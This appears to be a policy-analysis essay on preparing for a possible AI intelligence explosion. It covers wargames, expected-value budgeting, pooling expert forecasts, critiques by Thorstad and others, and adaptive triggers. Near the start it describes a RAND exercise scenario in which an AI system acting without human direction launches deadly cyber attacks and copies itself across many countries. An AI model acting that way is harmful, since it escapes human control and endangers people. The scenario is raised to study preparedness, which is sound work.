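These observations come from people who ran the game, not from a controlled experiment. The designers had also decided which technologies were possible and what they could do. If radical AI appears in most games, that may be because the rules include it. The players' behaviour is more informative, since the rules did not force them to race or to break an agreement.

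RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises concentrate on a single crisis. Participants play senior American national-security officials who must advise the president. In a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", cyber attacks cause deaths and damage, and the officials do not know at first whether a foreign state, some other group or AI acting without human direction is responsible. The right response depends on which it is, because retaliation might deter a government but would not stop an AI system that had copied itself on to computers in many countries. The exercise points to preparations that officials would need beforehand, including ways to trace such attacks, keep essential services running and talk to rival governments.

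RAND developed the "day after" format in the 1990s for nuclear and cyber crises. Players first deal with a future emergency, then return to the present and ask which earlier decisions would have helped. This is a good way to discover lead times. Suppose countries would need a year to negotiate limits on AI chips and another six months to train inspectors. If automated coding led to superintelligence in nine months, as in AI 2027, an agreement they began negotiating after coding was automated would come nine months too late.

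Exercises can also expose hidden assumptions. A company may plan to pause if its model looks dangerous, while its government assumes the company will keep going to stay ahead of China. Each plan seems sensible on its own, and the conflict becomes clear only when the two teams meet. However, RAND's exercise starts after something has gone badly wrong, so it provides little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion would produce that crisis.

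Some evidence suggests that role-play helps to predict decisions. In 2002 Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting what the parties to six real conflicts had decided. Role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, game theorists 37 per cent and people using unaided judgement 28 per cent. Green could check these predictions because he knew how the conflicts had ended. Nobody can yet check an exercise about superintelligence in this way, and people may behave differently when the consequences are real.

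Counting the outcomes of games would not produce a probability of an explosion either. Suppose that 30 of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising had ended in an international agreement. That 70 per cent would depend on who played, how the facilitators judged each move and how quickly the rules let AI improve. Playing more games would not correct for these choices, just as running more simulations of a growth model does not correct its assumptions.

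A forecaster could use the games for a narrower estimate, such as the chance that governments would agree to a pause if AI research were automated within a year. Even then, the players would need to resemble the real decision-makers, and the forecaster would need other evidence to estimate the chance that research is automated that quickly.

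## How to weigh a possibility whose probability is disputed

A government can set a budget without first agreeing on the probability of an intelligence explosion, because some decisions would be the same whichever estimate it accepted. The usual way to identify those decisions is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

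### A budget choice

In this invented example, a government has £100 million to spend over ten years preparing for either a pandemic or an intelligence explosion. A severe pandemic has a 20 per cent chance of occurring in that time and would kill 100,000 people. The money would prevent 1 per cent of those deaths, saving 200 lives on average (0.2 × 100,000 × 0.01).

The figures for an explosion are much less certain. Officials guess that an explosion would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster that killed 10 million people, and that the money would cut that chance to 9.9 per cent. The average number of lives saved is then 10,000 multiplied by the probability of an explosion.

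| Probability of an explosion | Lives saved by preparing for it | Lives saved by preparing for a pandemic | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 200 | Pandemic |
| 1% | 100 | 200 | Pandemic |
| 10% | 1,000 | 200 | Explosion |

The ranking changes at 2 per cent, so Marta and Jonas would choose differently if their estimates of 15 per cent and 1.5 per cent applied to these ten years. But if the pandemic programme saved 2,000 lives, both would choose it, and if it saved only 50, both would prepare for the explosion. Their disagreement affects the choice only when the break-even probability lies between their estimates, so officials should work out the break-even before they spend months arguing about how likely an explosion is.

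The break-even also depends on how much good the money does. If it cut the chance of disaster by a thousandth instead of a hundredth, the break-even would rise to 20 per cent, and even Marta would choose the pandemic programme. Past outbreaks provide some evidence of what pandemic spending achieves, but nobody has comparable evidence for an intelligence explosion.

Governments can also divide their money, and a risk that ranks second can still deserve some of it. Suppose each programme has diminishing returns, so that four times the money saves only twice as many lives. With a 1 per cent chance of an explosion, the best division is £80 million for the pandemic and £20 million for the explosion, which saves about 224 lives instead of 200.

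### Averaging a divided panel

Officials who want a single probability have to decide how to combine the experts' estimates. Suppose five experts put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 20, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 6.2 per cent.

Another method is to take the geometric mean of the experts' odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20 per cent chance has odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The geometric mean for the five experts, converted back to a probability, is 0.77 per cent. In the budget example, using this figure instead of the arithmetic mean changes the better choice from preparing for the explosion to preparing for the pandemic.

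The arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities makes sense if one expert has the right model and officials have no idea which. It gives the same result as calculating the expected lives saved under each expert's probability and then averaging the results.

The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage. If the experts all learn something that multiplies their odds by ten, the pooled odds also rise tenfold, so officials get the same result whether they combine the answers before or after the news. With the arithmetic mean, the result depends on the order. Here it would be 27 per cent if each expert updated first, but 40 per cent if officials averaged first and then updated the average.

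However, one extremely low answer can greatly lower the geometric mean. If the most sceptical expert said 0.0001 per cent instead of 0.01, the geometric mean would fall from 0.77 to 0.31 per cent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. An answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four experts said.

Experts disagree mostly about which model of research is right, which is a reason to prefer the arithmetic mean. That mean still depends on who is on the panel. Adding five more people who all said 0.1 per cent would halve it to 3.2 per cent. Months of discussion in the 2022 forecasting tournament did not bring experts and superforecasters into agreement, so officials should expect divided panels. They can calculate both averages, and if both lead to the same choice, they don't need to settle which average is right.

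### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Maximising expected value can lead to absurd choices when the stakes have no limit. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this in a 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging", a name coined by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with an enormous reward. Even if you give him only one chance in a quadrillion of keeping his word, handing over the wallet maximises expected value as long as he promises more than a quadrillion times what it is worth.

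Critics sometimes say that concern about an intelligence explosion works in the same way. The comparison is fair when an argument multiplies a minute probability by trillions of possible future people, but not when someone like Marta gives an explosion a 15 per cent chance and counts only people alive today, since households insure against fires that are far less likely than that.

The more relevant probability is the chance that a particular action changes the outcome. In the budget example, with an explosion at 1 per cent, the programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the disaster. A seat belt is less likely than that to save someone's life on an ordinary journey, but crash records show that seat belts do much more good than harm. No such record exists for the programme. If it also had a 1 in 150,000 chance of causing a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, perhaps by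 provoking a race between countries, its expected benefit would fall from 100 lives to 33.

One response to the mugging is to ignore any probability below some threshold, but the answer then depends on how people divide up the problem. A government with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would reject each of a thousand independent programmes with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, even though there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one would succeed. Another response is to put an upper limit on how good or bad any outcome can be. This stops the mugger from raising his offer forever, but people then have to agree on the limit.

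In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman reached a related conclusion about climate change, which he called the dismal theorem. It applies to outcomes with "fat tails", meaning that their probability falls only slowly as they get more extreme. Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural when data are scarce, because people are then uncertain even about how wide the range of outcomes is. Under his assumptions, there is no limit to what people should give up today to guard against catastrophe.

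A simplified version shows why. Suppose each step up in severity is half as likely as the one before but three times as harmful. Each step then adds 1.5 times as much expected harm as the last, so the total is infinite. If harm grew only 1.5 times per step, each step would add 0.75 times as much as the last, and the total would be finite.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about the tail and about how people value extreme losses. An obvious correction is to cap the harm, since a disaster cannot kill more people than exist, but the choice of cap can then determine the answer. In the example with tripling harm, if the first step adds 1.5 units of expected harm, the total is 170 when we stop after ten steps and almost 10,000 when we stop after twenty.

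The simplest growth model of AI research has the same weakness. If one simulation in a thousand reaches infinite capability before 2040, the average capability across all simulations that year is infinite, though the median may be ordinary. Weitzman's theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust an average that depends on a few extreme cases. It gives little support to unlimited spending, because the same reasoning would justify unlimited spending on every other danger with a fat tail.

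### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the estimated probability is much too high. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that its growth would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

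To reach the 2 per cent at which the budget choice changed, someone who starts with a 0.1 per cent probability of an explosion would need, by Bayes' rule, evidence about twenty times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. Someone who starts at 1 per cent would need evidence only about twice as likely.

Much of Thorstad's case concerns growth that slowed. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. A 1960 model of world population, fitted to a period of accelerating growth, implied an infinite population by 2026. He also warns about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process became instantaneous but the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast.

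Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's assumption that more intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in design ability. Chalmers supported it by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad points out that one example from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, cannot show that the relationship lasts through many rounds of improvement.

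That criticism is strong, but the general argument from diminishing returns is weaker. Progress can still accelerate in growth models of the AI research loop, even though they already include diminishing returns. The evidence from games also depends partly on the scale used to measure performance, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows.

Thorstad also argues against a very demanding claim. If AI research became ten times as fast and then hit the bottleneck he describes, the singularity hypothesis as he defines it would be false, but governments would still have to cope with the faster progress. His arguments should therefore lower the probability of the most extreme outcomes much more than the probability of a rapid but limited acceleration.

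*High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) separately disputes the common view that preventing human extinction is enormously valuable because humanity could have a very long future. If the risk stays high, surviving this century only exposes people to the next century's dangers.

Suppose humanity has a 20 per cent chance of extinction every century and each century it survives is equally valuable. Surviving this one is then worth five centuries on average, including the present one, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05 of a century. If the risk fell to 0.1 per cent in every later century, survival would be worth 1,000 centuries on average, and the same cut would be worth ten centuries, 200 times as much.

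People who think extinction is very likely in every century should therefore value a small reduction in this century's risk less than they might expect. Anyone who claims that such a reduction has astronomical value has to argue that the present is unusually dangerous and that later centuries will be much safer. Some believe that well-controlled superintelligence would make them safer, but that is another uncertain step. His argument does much less to weaken a case based on people alive today, such as the budget example.

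### Present harms

Critics also argue that talk of an intelligence explosion draws money and attention away from problems AI already causes. Thorstad cites a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that regretted a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes. He thinks people should concentrate on problems with stronger evidence, such as bias, lack of transparency and harm to labour markets. He adds that the singularity hypothesis helped shift charitable giving away from global health and development.

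This cost is real when money is limited. In the budget example, money spent preparing for an intelligence explosion can't be spent on the pandemic. An expected-value comparison can include present harms, and the stronger evidence about them favours spending on them because officials have a better idea of what the money would achieve.

But some work serves both purposes, so officials can fund it without choosing between present and future. A government team that can test whether an AI system helps people carry out cyber attacks is useful now and would be more useful during an intelligence explosion. The charge is more persuasive against research that would help only after AI became far more intelligent than people, such as work on rules for settling other star systems.

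### Deciding without a single probability

The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states a moderate version of the precautionary principle: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This principle is a reply to people who want proof of an intelligence explosion before doing anything, but it does not determine how much to spend.

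Stronger versions of the precautionary principle would ban an activity until its developers proved it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a rule can forbid every option, because banning a technology has dangers too. A halt to AI research might prevent a disaster but also delay treatments that would have saved lives. Precaution is most useful for comparing mistakes people can undo with mistakes they can't. A government can end a pause in research, but a company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

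Robust decision making is a method for finding a plan that does acceptably well across many futures. Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed it for long-term problems such as climate policy. Analysts test each plan against a wide range of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They often measure a plan's "regret" in a given future, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future.

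The losses in the following invented example are in billions of pounds.

| Plan | No explosion | Slow explosion | Fast explosion | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 40 | 500 | 400 |
| Impose strict limits now | 60 | 30 | 100 | 60 |
| Prepare, and impose limits when warning signs appear | 3 | 12 | 150 | 50 |

Waiting is best if no explosion comes, but it fails badly if a fast one does. The adaptive plan has the smallest maximum regret, but the warning it relies on might come too late. If a late warning raised the plan's loss in a fast explosion from 150 to 300, its maximum regret would be 200, and strict limits would look better.

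People who disagree about the odds can still use this method to examine where a plan fails. Probability still matters, since someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. The method can also show what a person would have to believe to choose a plan. If the only possible futures were no explosion and a fast one, strict limits would have a lower expected loss than the adaptive plan only if the fast explosion was more than about 53 per cent likely. With the late warning, the threshold would drop to 22 per cent.

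### Acting too early and too late

Sarma and colleagues at RAND take a similar approach, comparing AI planning with defence preparations for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001. They add that planning for a difficult case often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

They also argue that preparing too late would be worse than preparing too early. If AI transforms the world in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, dangerous systems could spread without safeguards. If the transformation doesn't come until 2050, governments that began preparing in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities and skilled staff that are useful anyway.

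Sarma and colleagues then give the case against relying too heavily on this argument. Badly designed early regulation can protect large companies from new competitors, obstruct open-source software and prevent defenders from using current AI. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument would also justify almost any spending on safety.

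The argument from unequal costs is strong for cheap preparations but can fail for expensive ones. If preparing unnecessarily costs £1 billion and failing to prepare would cost a net £99 billion, preparation is worthwhile when the probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1 per cent, so both Marta and Jonas should support it. If the preparation cost £10 billion, the threshold would be about 9 per cent, and only Marta should support it.

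### Choosing a trigger

An adaptive plan needs to specify what would make a government change course. Sarma and colleagues suggest two examples: AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than 50 per cent of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume a long wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, propose a similar threshold, the point at which half of machine-learning researchers' labour is automated. They worry that if every advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious has begun, so they argue for deciding beforehand what will count as the beginning.

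A threshold of 50 per cent is easy to remember, but it may come too late. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its research in August 2026, and METR estimated that the company's pace of progress had already doubled by October. Companies can also measure the share of research led by AI in different ways.

A better approach is to estimate how long a response would take and count back from when it is needed. Suppose a government needs 18 months to arrange limits and wants them in place before AI does all the research. If the share of research done by AI rises by 25 percentage points every six months, it will rise by 75 points in that time. The government would have to begin when the share is 25 per cent, about the level that Anthropic reported for August.

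Sarma and colleagues themselves warn against treating such indicators as automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. People disagree about what it means when AI reaches a threshold, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to guide ongoing assessment, without committing to specific responses.

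That caution is sensible for drastic measures, but a trigger that doesn't commit anyone to act is easy to ignore. A government could instead commit itself to a modest first step. For example, once a company's automated share passed the threshold, independent evaluators would inspect its data and ministers would have to publish a decision within a month.

### Which preparations cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of an intelligence explosion this century above one half, and consider a start within the next ten years quite possible. They expect it to compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, but they expect people and institutions to continue at roughly their present speed.

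"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues against concentrating on making superintelligence safe and then letting it solve everything else. The paper agrees that some work can wait. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for instance, there is less reason to expand today's manual search for new drugs. But it identifies several kinds of preparation that people can't put off.

Some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. A small group could use fairly advanced AI to seize control of a country, and a later superintelligence might then belong to that group. Some work, such as negotiating treaties, building institutions and training officials, takes years however capable AI becomes.

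Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will lead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of controlling all of them. Once one country had clearly won, it would have much less reason to share.

Early work can also affect who gets help from advanced AI and when. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing rules that prevent civil servants from using the best systems securely, and deciding in advance how an AI should respond if a president's order appears to conflict with the constitution.

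"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" argues that much of this preparation is "low-cost when it is not needed", and compares it to home insurance, which people cannot buy once they see smoke. The comparison shows why waiting for certainty is a mistake. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because insurers set premiums from records of many past fires, and there are no such records for intelligence explosions. Some of the proposals would also be expensive, such as spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries.

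Critics dispute the forecast behind the proposals. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the total research labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. The calculation counts yearly gains from better chips and software towards AI's research labour but not towards that of human researchers, who also use them. It also assumes that several trends will continue, and critics doubt that good test scores show that AI can do research across all fields. These are strong objections to placing confidence in the forecast, but they weaken the case for preparations that need few resources much less, because such preparations would be worthwhile even if an intelligence explosion were far less likely.

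One suggestion, to start the intelligence explosion earlier so that it lasts longer and its fastest phase is less extreme, could be harmful if the forecast is wrong. For example, improving algorithms now would leave fewer software gains for later. But if the research loop would otherwise have faded out, this would speed up AI for no benefit, and nobody could reverse it.

### Testing actions against short and long timelines

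An action is easiest to justify if it would help whether AI takes over AI research in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, or only around 2050.

| Action | If automation comes in 2027 | If it comes around 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Give independent evaluators access to companies' research data | Can provide warning within months | Builds a long record and better methods |
| Decide who can order an emergency pause, and rehearse it | Useful immediately | Cheap to keep up to date |
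| Let officials use advanced AI securely | Helps them keep up | Improves ordinary government work |
| Negotiate international limits and ways to verify them | May come too late, but a partial agreement could help | Leaves time to build trust and test inspections |
| Train a new generation of specialists | Most would qualify too late | Very useful |
| Set up systems to support displaced workers | Probably only partly ready | Useful, and payments can wait until jobs disappear |
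| Halt the training of more advanced AI now | May buy time that nothing else can | Delays benefits, and governments may have to repeat it |

The first three pass easily. International negotiations pass too, because the downside of starting them is small compared with that of being late. Training specialists makes sense only as part of a wider programme, since it would help little on the shorter timeline. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritise what they can finish quickly.

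Sarma and colleagues also recommend continuous support for AI research, computing infrastructure and talent, whatever the timeline. This recommendation is harder to defend under the shorter timeline. If AI research is close to sustaining itself, subsidizing the training of larger models could make the intelligence explosion happen sooner. Support for security and testing is defensible under both timelines, but general support for faster AI development is defensible under the shorter one only if leading the race is worth the added risk.

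Whether to halt more advanced training is the clearest example of a decision that depends on the disputed probability. With the invented losses used earlier and a late warning, strict limits would be worthwhile only if a fast explosion were more than 22 per cent likely. Marta and Jonas both think it less likely than that, so neither would support them. A shorter pause that gave the same protection but cost only £20 billion if it proved unnecessary would lower the threshold to about 8 per cent, so Marta would support it but Jonas would not.
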